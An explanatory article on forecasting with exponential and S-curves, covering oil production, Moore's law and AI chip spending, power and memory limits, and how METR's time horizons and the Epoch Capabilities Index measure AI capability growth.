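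Oil is the longest-running case. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that US oil production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. His method amounts to fitting an S-curve to cumulative production. US output did peak in 1970, but world output kept rising, and many later forecasters wrongly predicted an imminent peak. Not all of them fitted S-curves directly, but they had unusually good conditions for forecasting, with decades of data and a quantity that everyone agrees is finite.

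Logistic fits can work very well late in the curve. *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (2024) fits one to the cumulative output of US crude oil extracted by the standard method. The data cover 85% of the curve, and the uncertainty on the ceiling is only ±2.8%. That figure comes from lookup tables like those described in *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of forecasting methods. The tables give the uncertainty in each of the curve's three unknowns, based on the share of the curve that the data cover, the error in each data point and the confidence level required. They are useful once a curve has visibly flattened, but circular earlier on, because nobody can tell what share of the curve the data cover without already knowing its ceiling.

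### "Every exponential ends"

People often respond to a steep chart by saying that every exponential ends, which is true of anything that uses up space, energy, money or people. A long discussion on the forum LessWrong, under the post *all exponentials are eventually s curves*, contains strong arguments on both sides.

Some people argue that every forecast of exponential growth should show the curve eventually flattening, because everyone knows it will. They warn that some readers take charts without the flattening literally and make bad financial decisions. In their view, a modeller who expects growth to continue for a long time should explain why and give a range for the ceiling and the midpoint. Opponents answer that a model can be accurate over a limited range without describing what happens outside it. For example, a physicist can predict where a baseball will land by treating gravity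 as constant, though it weakens with height. They also object that people who draw the flattening tend to assume growth is already halfway to the ceiling, when it may be only 1% of the way there.

Misjudging how close a quantity is to its ceiling can produce large errors in either direction. Suppose it now doubles every four months. If it is at 1% of its ceiling, it will grow about 40-fold over the next two years, and a forecaster who assumes it is halfway there will predict a doubling, which is too low by a factor of about 20. If it is halfway there, it will double, and a forecaster who assumes an exponential will predict 64-fold growth, which is too high by a factor of 32. An S-curve forecast is therefore no more cautious than an exponential one, and it is only as good as the reason for placing the ceiling where it is.

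Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, collects examples of people who said too early that a trend was levelling off in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026). The International Energy Agency's yearly outlook repeatedly forecast that additions of solar power would level off, but they kept growing. The United Nations repeatedly forecast that falling birth rates would steady, but they kept falling. Alexander's top example is an S-curve that *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted to the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. He chose these cases because they failed, and Hubbert's forecast for the United States would belong on a list of successes. The failures still show that knowing a trend must end has not helped experts predict when.

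Alexander recommends Lindy's law for someone who knows nothing about a process. Under this rule, a trend should last about as long again as it already has. If AI's current trend began in 2019, it has run for seven years and should run for about seven more. He puts the chance that it ends within two years at 22%, or 2/(7 + 2). The calculation assumes a Pareto distribution, a standard way to represent ignorance about the size of something.

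The answer Lindy's law gives depends on which quantity the forecaster claims to be ignorant about. Applying it to the age of the trend gives seven more years of growth. Sandberg and colleagues point out that applying the same distribution to the trend's level makes twice the present level the best guess for the ceiling. For a quantity that doubles every four months, that is four more months of growth. Neither result is a more neutral starting point than the other, though Sandberg and colleagues warn that the guess from the level is regularly far too low. Alexander regards Lindy's law as a fallback and thinks it best to understand the process that generates the trend.

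### Taking the ceiling from outside the data

In most cases, understanding the process means finding its ceiling from something other than the curve. If a quantity grows by a factor g each year, it reaches gⁿ times its present level after n years. Setting gⁿ equal to the headroom gives

years left = ln(headroom) / ln(yearly growth factor)

For a falling price, the headroom is the present price divided by the lowest possible price, and g is the factor by which the price falls each year.

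| Headroom | Doubling every two years | Doubling every year | Doubling every four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 years | 1 year | 4 months |
| 10 | 6.6 years | 3.3 years | 1.1 years |
| 100 | 13.3 years | 6.6 years | 2.2 years |
| 1,000 | 19.9 years | 10 years | 3.3 years |

The formula gives the date when the present exponential would reach the ceiling if it never slowed. A logistic curve would be only about halfway to the ceiling by then. With a headroom of 10 and a four-month doubling time, the formula gives 13.3 months, and the logistic's inflection point comes after 12.7. The curve that Sandberg and colleagues use has no damping until half the ceiling, so its inflection point comes after about 9 months. The choice of curve therefore changes the date by a few months, whereas a fit without a known ceiling can be wrong by any amount.

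The estimate of the ceiling can be rough, because the time to reach it depends on its logarithm. Suppose spending on some technology takes 0.1% of the world's economic output and triples every year. It would reach 10% of output in 4.2 years and all of it in 6.3, so a tenfold disagreement about the ceiling moves the date by only 2.1 years. Whichever share is the true limit, tripling can't last beyond about six years. This is the best point in favour of people who say that every exponential ends, because a fast exponential soon reaches even a very distant ceiling.

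A rough estimate of the ceiling is less useful for forecasting how high a curve will go than for forecasting when it will stop growing. In a simple model of an epidemic, infections stop growing when a share 1 − 1/R₀ of the population has caught the disease, where R₀ is the number of people each case infects at the start. That share is 50% if R₀ is 2 and 67% if R₀ is 3. If cases double every three days, they go from the lower ceiling to the higher one in just over a day, so the difference hardly affects the timing. In a country of 60 million, however, it amounts to 10 million infections. R₀ is also uncertain early in an epidemic, and people change their behaviour when they hear the forecast.

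A forecaster without an independent estimate of the ceiling can instead use an independent estimate of when the turning point will come. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* examined the Zika outbreaks in Brazil in 2015 and 2016, where estimates of the final size stabilized only once the data extended slightly past the turning point. Mosquitoes carry Zika, and their numbers in Brazil drop sharply from May each year, so the turning point would probably come before May 2016. Fixing the turning point in advance at an assumed date made the estimates of the final size converge as data came in, and they were more accurate when the assumed date was closer to the true one.

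Sandberg and colleagues tested how much knowing the growth rate helps in estimating the ceiling of a logistic curve. They took five noisy points from before the inflection point of a curve with a ceiling of 1, and estimated the ceiling 500 times. The average estimate was 0.88 when they did not know the growth rate and 1.04 when they did. This improvement is less impressive than it looks, because they had assumed before seeing any data that the ceiling was equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 2. The middle of that range is 1, the true ceiling, so a method that ignored the data and always guessed the middle would have been closer than either average.

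An early COVID-19 paper offers a rule of thumb that forecasts become reliable after a curve passes a third of its ceiling. The rule seems trustworthy only when the ceiling comes from independent evidence. If the ceiling is instead estimated by fitting the curve, and the estimate is ten times too low, a curve at 4% of its true ceiling will appear to be at 40%.

Some outside ceilings are firmer than others. A share of households can't exceed 100%. The number of people who can catch a disease or buy a phone also has a hard upper limit, although the curve may stop well below it. Physical limits are firm when they follow from a law of nature, but much less firm when they describe what engineers can do now. Budget limits depend on what people are willing to pay, which can change. A ceiling also has to apply to the thing being forecast, so a test's maximum score can't be used as a limit on AI ability.

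### When a successor passes the ceiling

The opposite mistake is to treat the limit of one technology as the limit of the whole field. Alexander gives the example of the aircraft speed record, which rose through three or four generations of engines, beginning with propellers. Each generation improved until it neared its limit and was replaced by the next. An engineer who correctly estimated the propeller's limit would still have underestimated how fast later aircraft would fly. Alexander says the record stopped at about 3,500 km/h because no government or company wanted to pay for anything faster. The arrival of a successor therefore depends partly on economics.

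*Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (2025), which models the development of AI as a series of overlapping logistic curves, cites evidence from the historian of technology Arnulf Grübler that canals, railways, motorways and airlines also each spread along a logistic curve. A curve that fits the canal data well predicts the final length of the canals, but not how much transport there will be overall. Similarly, the close fit to US crude oil covers only conventional extraction, and hydraulic fracturing has since raised total US output above its 1970 record.

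Even the ceiling of a single technology can move. In *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve* (1992), Clayton Christensen found that computer disk drive components improved along S-curves, but the curves flattened at different levels in different companies. Some companies got far more out of an old component than rivals that had moved on to a new one. He suggested that progress may stall because a company forecasts that a technology is mature and stops investing in it, so a flat curve can reflect spending as much as physical limits.

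Sood and Tellis (2005), in *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation*, challenge the S-curve. They examined 14 technologies in four markets and found long periods without improvement, broken by sharp jumps. The performance curves of rival technologies sometimes crossed more than once and sometimes never, whereas in the usual account a new technology starts below the old one, crosses it once and ends above it.

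Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, presented a forecasting model called Step and Wait, which predicts how large a technology's next jump in performance will be and when it will come. They compared it with eight alternatives, including exponential, logistic and Gompertz curves, using a total of 804 years of data on 25 technologies in six markets. Step and Wait gave better predictions than the traditional curves. They found that Moore's law did not hold for every technology, even within a single market, and that more recent technologies improve faster than older ones. When more technologies compete in a market, the jumps get smaller and the waits longer.

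The researchers were testing their own model. The steps may also come partly from the measurement, because the performance of the best product on sale can change only when someone releases a better one. Even so, their results make it unsafe to infer a ceiling from a few years without improvement, as people fitting S-curves often do, because in many of these markets another jump followed.

A forecaster can state whether a ceiling applies to one technology or to the whole field, and then ask separately whether a successor will arrive in time. A technology that doubles every year and can improve another tenfold has 3.3 years of growth left. If a successor with a ceiling 100 times higher takes over before then and keeps up the pace, the field has about 10 years left. Almost all of the uncertainty in such a forecast is about whether the successor will come, which fitting a curve to the present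 technology's data can't resolve. Better evidence would be how often successors have appeared in that field before, how long the gaps between them were, and whether a candidate already works outside the laboratory.

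## Measuring growth in computing

Computing has the longest record of the three fields, and its growth has continued even as several technologies reached their limits. Forecasters can choose from many data series, some of which have recently sped up while others have slowed. The table lists the main ones. It gives AI computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (the most widely used AI chips of 2023 and 2024) needed to match a system's peak speed.

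| Series | Growth per year | Latest value | Against earlier growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1.4× since 1971 | 208 billion (Nvidia's Blackwell, 2024) | Slower on each piece of silicon |
| AI-chip performance per watt | 1.3× to 1.4× | 2.1 trillion operations a second (2024) | Steady |
| AI-chip performance per dollar | 1.5× since 2023 | 1.4 trillion bit-operations a second (late 2025) | Steady, in jumps |
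| Largest AI supercomputers | 2.5×, 2019 to 2025 | 1.5 million H100-equivalents (November 2026) | Faster since 2024 |
| AI computing power sold per quarter | 2.5× since 2024 | Over 15 million H100-equivalents sold in all (January 2026) | Slower than in 2023 |
| Capital spending of four companies | 1.8× in 2026 | $720–740 billion planned | Faster |

Nearly all the AI figures come from Epoch AI or from *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which Epoch AI staff co-wrote, so an error in Epoch AI's chip data could affect several rows.

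### Moore's law and what has slowed

Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year. In 1975 he changed his forecast to a doubling every two years. Intel's 4004 processor of 1971 had about 2,300 transistors, and Nvidia's H100 of 2022 has 80 billion. That is 25 doublings in 51 years, or one every two years.

Some of that growth came from making chips bigger. The 4004 covered about 12 square millimetres and the H100 covers 814, so the number of transistors per square millimetre doubled only every 2.7 years. The machines that print chips can expose about 858 square millimetres at a time, so the H100 is already close to the maximum size. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, got round this limit by joining two pieces of silicon in one package. Transistors per package rose 2.6-fold in two years, which is faster than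 Moore's law, but transistors per piece of silicon rose 1.3-fold, a doubling every five years. Nvidia made both generations with nearly the same manufacturing process, so these two chips can't establish a trend, but a forecaster has to say which count the forecast uses.

For decades, smaller transistors were also faster and used less power. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974. The energy a transistor uses each time it switches is roughly C·V², where C is its capacitance (how much charge it holds per volt) and V is the voltage. Under what is now called Dennard scaling, engineers shrink every dimension by a factor κ and lower the voltage by the same factor, so C·V² falls by κ³. The same area then holds κ² times as many transistors, each switching κ times as fast, so the heat per square millimetre stays the same.

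Dennard scaling, in which voltage falls in proportion to transistor size, ended around 2005, when engineers could no longer lower the voltage much without transistors leaking too much current. If the voltage stays fixed, shrinking a transistor's dimensions by a factor of κ cuts the energy per switch only by a factor of κ. For a generation that doubles the density, κ is about 1.4, so the energy saving dropped from 2.8-fold to 1.4-fold. At an unchanged clock speed, each square millimetre then produces 1.4 times as much heat. Clock speeds have stayed at a few billion cycles a second since.

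The cost of a transistor has probably stopped falling too, although estimates conflict. Milind Shah, an engineer at Google, argued in 2023 that it had been flat since the 28-nanometre generation of about 2012. Intel claimed in 2017 that its own cost per transistor was still falling. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared Moore's law dead in 2022 while defending the prices of new graphics cards, so he had an interest in the claim. Moore's 1965 article was about the number of components per chip at which each component cost least, so by his original definition a flat cost matters more than the number of transistors.

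### Forecasts that Moore's law would end

Engineers have been predicting the end of Moore's law for decades. Many once expected that printing circuits with light would fail at about one micron, a thousandth of a millimetre, because that is close to the wavelength of light. Manufacturers moved to shorter wavelengths and now print features far smaller than a tenth of a micron. In 1999 the Intel engineer Paul Packan warned in *Science* that transistors were approaching limits that nobody knew how to overcome. Intel kept improving them by stretching the silicon to speed up the current, starting in 2003, and by adopting a new insulating material in 2007.

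Most of these forecasters were right about the limits of the methods they knew, but wrongly assumed that no successor would arrive in time. Their failures don't show that every limit can be overcome. Nobody has found a replacement for falling voltages in two decades, for example. Moore said in 2015 that his law would die within the next decade or so, and he may be right for transistors on a single piece of silicon.

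### How fast AI chips improve

AI chips have improved faster than transistor counts alone would suggest. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, estimates that performance on 16-bit calculations has grown 36% a year, and credits both rising transistor counts and designs specialised for AI. Growth rates differ by number format, with *Trends in AI Supercomputers* giving 28% a year for 32-bit numbers and 38% for 16-bit numbers. A forecaster who switches formats when AI developers do also adds a one-off gain to the trend each time.

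Performance per watt has grown steadily, with leading chips doubling their efficiency every two years, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). The efficiency of whole AI supercomputers, including cooling and networking, has grown 1.34-fold a year, close to the 1.31-fold a year that the most efficient conventional supercomputers achieved between 2013 and 2023. Better cooling contributed less than 5% a year and can add little more, because data centres already use little power outside the computing equipment. Shrinking transistors at a fixed voltage would give only about 1.2-fold a year if density doubled every two years, so much of the gain must have come from better design.

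Growth in performance per dollar is harder to interpret because it has been uneven. Epoch AI divided the combined performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter since 2023 by the inflation-adjusted amount spent on them. It measured performance in bit-operations (the number of operations times the bits in each number) so that it could compare chips built for different number formats. The fitted growth rate is 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. But performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips.

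The surge since mid-2024 looks more like a jump within an old trend than a new trend, although those three years alone might suggest a dramatic speed-up. The same source compares Nvidia's P100 of 2016 with its GB300 of 2025, which costs 5.5 times as much and is about 200 times as fast. That is a 37-fold gain in performance per dollar over nine years, which is also 49% a year, though two chips are thin evidence. The average also depends on the mix of chips being bought. Epoch AI prices Google's and Amazon's own chips at what the companies pay their manufacturing partners, and Nvidia's at a market price that includes a large profit margin. A shift towards Google's chips would therefore improve the average even if no chip improved.

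### More chips, better chips and more money

The fastest-growing measures of computing reflect both better chips and more of them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* fitted its trends to the 57 machines that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started up between 2019 and early 2025. The number of chips and the performance per chip each grew 1.6-fold a year, so each accounts for half of the growth in total performance on a logarithmic scale.

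This split understates the role of money, because the better chips were also more expensive. Hardware costs grew 1.9-fold a year while the number of chips grew 1.6-fold, so the cost per chip, including the equipment around it, rose about 1.19-fold a year (1.9/1.6). Higher spending therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the growth, not half. Total power demand doubled every year, so each chip and its supporting equipment needed about 1.25 times as much power as the year before.

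The same calculation gives a less stable result for the whole market. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates of spending on AI chips, added up by year in the table, come to about $39 billion in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025.

| | 2023 to 2024 | 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI chips | 3.1× | 1.6× |
| Performance per dollar | 1.23× | 1.91× |
| Computing power bought | 3.8× | 3.1× |
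| Share of growth due to spending | 85% | 43% |

Over the two years, computing power bought rose about 12-fold and spending rose fivefold. Higher spending accounts for 65% of the growth in computing power, and it also accounted for most of the growth in the supercomputers. In 2025, however, better chips contributed more than half of the growth, so a forecaster who assumed that the 2024 split would stay fixed would have been wrong within a year.

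In 2026, higher spending probably again contributed more to the growth in computing power than better performance per dollar did. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on long-lived assets such as buildings and equipment (capital spending) in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. In the spring, the four companies planned to spend about $725 billion over the year, 77% more than in 2025, and by late October their plans totaled $720–740 billion. If spending on chips also grew about 1.84-fold while computing power sold grew 2.5-fold, performance per dollar improved about 1.36-fold and spending again accounts for two-thirds of the growth. This is a rough estimate, because capital spending includes land, buildings and warehouses, and the four companies don't buy all the world's AI chips.

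The total computing power in use is less certain than quarterly sales. The 15 million total in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) covers all chips sold up to early January. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, this includes some delivered chips that have not been switched on and does not subtract retired chips. The ranges around Epoch AI's estimates typically span a factor of two.

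Epoch AI's growth rates of 3.3-fold a year since 2022 and 2.5-fold since 2024 describe quarterly sales, although it presents them as growth in "capacity". Growth in the installed total responds more slowly to changes in sales growth. According to Epoch AI, the total tripled in 2025, and additions were 2.7 times those of 2024. If the total at the end of 2024 was 1, additions were 2 in 2025 and 0.74 in 2024, so the total at the end of 2023 was 0.26 and it grew almost fourfold during 2024. If additions now grow 2.5-fold a year, the total will grow 2.7-fold in 2026 and 2.6-fold in 2027. The total's growth rate can therefore keep falling for years after sales begin growing at a constant rate.

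It is unclear whether sales are still slowing. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a slowdown since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant and may be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. By contrast, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, shipments from Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. The number of chips rose 65%. These figures cover one quarter from one supplier, so they don't outweigh the market trend.

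Growth in the computing power of the largest site, by contrast, has sped up. Epoch AI finds that it has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. That is about 1.3 times as many doublings per year as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found. That paper forecast that the largest site would have 500,000 H100-equivalents in June 2026, but Meta's Prometheus site already had about 760,000 in late May. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the largest site is now Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1.5 million.

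The starting date exaggerates this speed-up. In the supercomputer paper's table, the largest known machine grew from about 3,500 H100-equivalents in June 2019 to 24,600 in June 2024, only 1.5-fold a year, and then reached 200,000 by March 2025. The data set covers an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so part of the jump may reflect machines the researchers missed earlier. Known construction plans suggest slower growth ahead. The largest expected site is Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, which would mean a doubling about every eleven months from now. Gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build, so any larger site finished by then would probably have to be under way already.

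The computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, faster than any of the hardware series. It is a poor measure of progress in computing, though, because companies have also been making training runs about 1.4 times longer each year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* calculates that if this continued, the largest runs would take 16 months by 2030, longer than the duration earlier research found to be best.

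### Ceilings on spending, power and memory

The headroom formula divides the logarithm of the headroom by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor to estimate when present growth would hit an assumed ceiling. Doubling the ceiling adds one doubling time, because ln(2H)/ln g equals ln H/ln g plus ln 2/ln g. For most of the quantities below, an error of a factor of two in the ceiling therefore moves the date by only about a year.

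Spending has already passed one possible limit, the cash that the companies' businesses generate. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. It did so for at least the first four combined. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the *Financial Times*, gives a shortfall of $45.2 billion for Google, Meta and Amazon and a surplus of $18.6 billion for Microsoft, a net shortfall of $26.6 billion. Over the first nine months, the four spent $496.7 billion and generated $498 billion in operating cash flow, according to the Turkish article *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*.

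The companies responded by raising money from outside. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Alphabet plans to issue $85 billion in shares and Meta $95 billion, and that the four companies lost about $900 billion in market value the day after announcing their results. The limit on spending now depends on how much investors will fund, which is hard to measure. Bank of America estimates spending of up to $1,163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. That would be about 60% above the four companies' plans for 2026, so even a high forecast implies that spending growth will slow.

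Operating cash flow grew 24% over the year, so a spending limit tied to it also rises. The formula therefore uses the ratio of spending's growth factor to cash flow's, 1.78/1.24, or about 1.44. If investors let the four companies spend up to twice their operating cash flow, the headroom is 2 and the companies would reach the limit in 1.9 years. At four times cash flow, they would reach it in 3.8 years.

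Epoch AI estimates that running all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts, roughly the peak demand of New York State. The estimate multiplies the chips' rated power by 2.5 to cover cooling, networking and other equipment. If computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and efficiency 1.34-fold, demand for electricity will grow about 1.87-fold a year. One possible ceiling is 175 gigawatts, which is 5% of the roughly 3,500 gigawatts the world generates on average. Epoch AI's documentation for its sales data gives a multiplier of roughly two, which would lower the estimate to 24 gigawatts and delay reaching that ceiling by about four months.

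A single site has a much tighter limit. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projected that the leading machine would need 9 gigawatts in 2030, the output of nine nuclear reactors, and expected severe problems with permits and equipment at that scale. Today's largest sites are approaching one gigawatt. Companies can spread a training run over several sites, as Google DeepMind and OpenAI reportedly have, so this limit does not apply to AI computing as a whole.

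Memory is another possible limit. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor, and the amount they need is growing faster than their speed. The H100 has 80 gigabytes and the GB300 has 288, a 3.6-fold increase, while speed on 8-bit numbers rose about 2.5-fold. Memory makers can convert ordinary memory lines to produce it, so the limit is their total memory output. The table assumes, for illustration, that AI chips now take a fifth of that output and that their needs grow 2.5-fold a year.

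| Quantity | Present level | Growth per year | Assumed ceiling | Date reached | If the ceiling doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending, four companies | About equal to operating cash flow | 1.44× relative to cash flow | Twice operating cash flow | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Electricity for all AI chips | 30 GW, end of 2025 | 1.87× | 175 GW | Late 2028 | Late 2029 |
| Electricity for the largest site | About 1 GW | 2.0× | 9 GW | Early 2030 | Early 2031 |
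| Memory | A fifth of output (assumed) | 2.5× | All present output | Mid-2028 | Mid-2029 |

Growth would probably slow before these dates, and it may already have begun to slow. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because capacity from outside suppliers was delayed, according to Fitzgerald.

Computing power would keep growing if spending levelled off, but more slowly. With flat budgets and performance per dollar still improving by 49% a year, the computing power bought each year would double every 20 months instead of every nine. If electricity were the limit, computing power would grow only as fast as energy efficiency improved, doubling every two years or a little more. A forecaster who expects spending to level off in 2028 should therefore use the slower growth rate from that date.

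## Measuring growth in AI capability

AI capability has no natural unit like a chip's operations per second, so researchers build scales from AI systems' test results, and the growth rate they find depends partly on how they build the scale. Most arguments about whether AI is speeding up rely on two of these scales, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

### How METR estimates a time horizon

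METR's current test suite has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scores each answer automatically. METR explains its procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates with new results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, add details from their reanalysis of METR's data. The procedure has four steps:

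1. METR times people on each task. It pays skilled professionals, usually about four per task, to finish as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which keeps one very slow attempt from dominating. For 29% of the tasks METR has no valid times and uses an expert's estimate.
2. METR runs the AI system on each task, typically six to eight times, without human help. Each run counts as a success or a failure.
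3. METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success, p, to the task's length, t:

   p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Each AI system has its own fitted values of h and β. Tasks from a large family of similar tasks get less weight in the fit. When t equals h, the formula gives p = 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon.

This is the equation for test scores given earlier, with ln h as the system's ability and ln t as the task's difficulty. The 80% horizon is h·4^(−1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1 and a sixteenth if β is 0.5.

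A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours. In a post on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) corrects the common misreading that an AI system can work alone for that long. AI systems usually finish these tasks several times faster than a person. The two hours are also for someone new to the project, like a freelancer, and an experienced colleague might need far less time. A 50% horizon is an average, and the chance of success varies among tasks of that length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

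### From 3.5 minutes to at least 16 hours

| AI system | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours |

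The first five values come from January 2026, when METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228. In March METR corrected a fitting mistake, which lowered recent horizon estimates by up to 20%. The value for Claude Opus 4.6 includes this correction. The uncertainty is large even in the middle of the table, where the 95% interval for GPT-5 runs from two to eight hours.

The horizon grew about 200-fold in the 35 months from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, doubling every four and a half months. METR's estimates of the doubling time range from three to seven months, depending on the starting date and the set of tasks. All the trends in this table end with Claude Opus 4.5.

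| Data window | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | Old or new suite | 196 days (about 7 months) | 3.6× |
| Since 2023 | Old suite | 165 days | 4.6× |
| Since 2023 | New suite | 131 days | 6.9× |
| Since 2024 | Old suite | 109 days | 10× |
| Since 2024 | New suite | 89 days | 17× |

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, reports the seven-month figure as its main result. The often-quoted "every four months" has at least two sources. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives it as a possible faster pace during 2024, and the 131-day estimate also rounds to four months. It is not a midpoint between 89 days and seven months.

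Changing only the tasks shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. On the new suite, two versions of GPT-4 scored 35% and 57% lower than before, while GPT-5 scored 55% higher. Lowering the early scores and raising the later ones made the growth trend steeper, although the AI systems were the same. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

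A forecast depends heavily on the window used to estimate the doubling time. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the horizon a year later would be 44 hours with a 196-day doubling time and about 210 hours with an 89-day doubling time. A post called *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing. Companies could then no longer speed up progress just by shifting more of their budget to reinforcement learning.

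The newest measurements don't show such a slowdown, at least on tasks that a program can check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) is METR's latest capability update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds much longer and more open-ended tasks and finds that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. AI systems did worse on work that required judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

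METR fits an exponential curve because that curve matched the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It doesn't fit a logistic curve because it sees no slowdown in the data, though other researchers have fitted an S-curve to the same series.

### Why equal multiples are not equal progress

Nguyen and Fithian found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows the two steps as equal progress because both are tenfold increases. They replaced ln t in METR's equation with a flexible curve that converts human time into difficulty for an AI system, and fitted a single curve to all 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. The curve rises steadily for most lengths but is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person 25 minutes is barely harder for an AI system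 than one that takes 3 minutes.

To test whether the extra flexibility helped, the two statisticians divided the task families into five groups and predicted the results for each group from the other four. Both of their models beat the straight-line version on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from AI systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The improvement was clear only when the systems were pooled, because for most individual systems it was too small to distinguish from chance.

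Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend, which they call "entirely empirical" because METR's statistical model doesn't use release dates. They also estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it into minutes. After a simple rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to METR's published horizons, and closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons were. METR's chart therefore shows ability well, but its labels in minutes are misleading in places. The flat stretch also can't explain the faster growth since 2024, because ability follows the published line too.

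Nobody knows how quickly difficulty rises with task length beyond 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks in the suite METR studied. If it rises slowly, small gains in ability could extend time horizons from days to weeks, and if it rises steeply, even large gains could barely extend them. For some kinds of work, human time is a poor guide to difficulty. When METR tried the method on video understanding, it found only a low correlation between how long people took and whether AI systems succeeded.

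### What a point on the ECI means

The ECI uses the same family of equations without connecting ability to human time. This lets Epoch AI combine very different tests, but the scale has no natural units. The predicted results would stay the same if Epoch AI added 50 to every system's ability and every question's difficulty, or if it doubled all the abilities and difficulties and halved the parameter for how sharply questions separate strong systems from weak ones.

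"Exponential" therefore has no fixed meaning for the index itself. If a score rises from 100 to 115 in a year, it grows by 15%. If 50 is subtracted from every score, the same progress becomes a rise from 50 to 65, or 30%. Shifting or rescaling the scores keeps a straight line straight and leaves the ratio between two slopes unchanged, so the 1.9-fold speed-up that Epoch AI found is the same on any of these versions.

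To express this growth as an exponential, a forecaster has to convert ECI points into a quantity with a true zero. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to a doubling of the 80% time horizon. At that rate, the index's gain of 15 points a year since April 2024 is a doubling every 4 months, and its earlier gain of 8 points a year is a doubling every 7.5 months. These doubling times are close to METR's, but the match is weak confirmation because the rule comes from AI systems that METR had already measured.

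Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that even the ratio of slopes assumes too much. He argues that to say AI is improving exponentially or slowing down, people need a scale on which every unit is the same amount of improvement, as every degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. He thinks no such scale exists for AI capability. For example, stretching the part of the ECI below its April 2024 level by a factor of 1.9 would remove the speed-up without changing any system's rank.

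The ECI's equation gives a reason not to stretch the index's scale, because each extra point multiplies the odds of a correct answer to a given question by the same factor. A point is therefore a consistent unit of test performance, though not necessarily of usefulness. A rise from 50% to 67% correct doubles the odds, as does a rise from 98% to 99%. The second rise may be far more useful for a task where a single mistake does serious harm, but may make almost no difference for a first draft.

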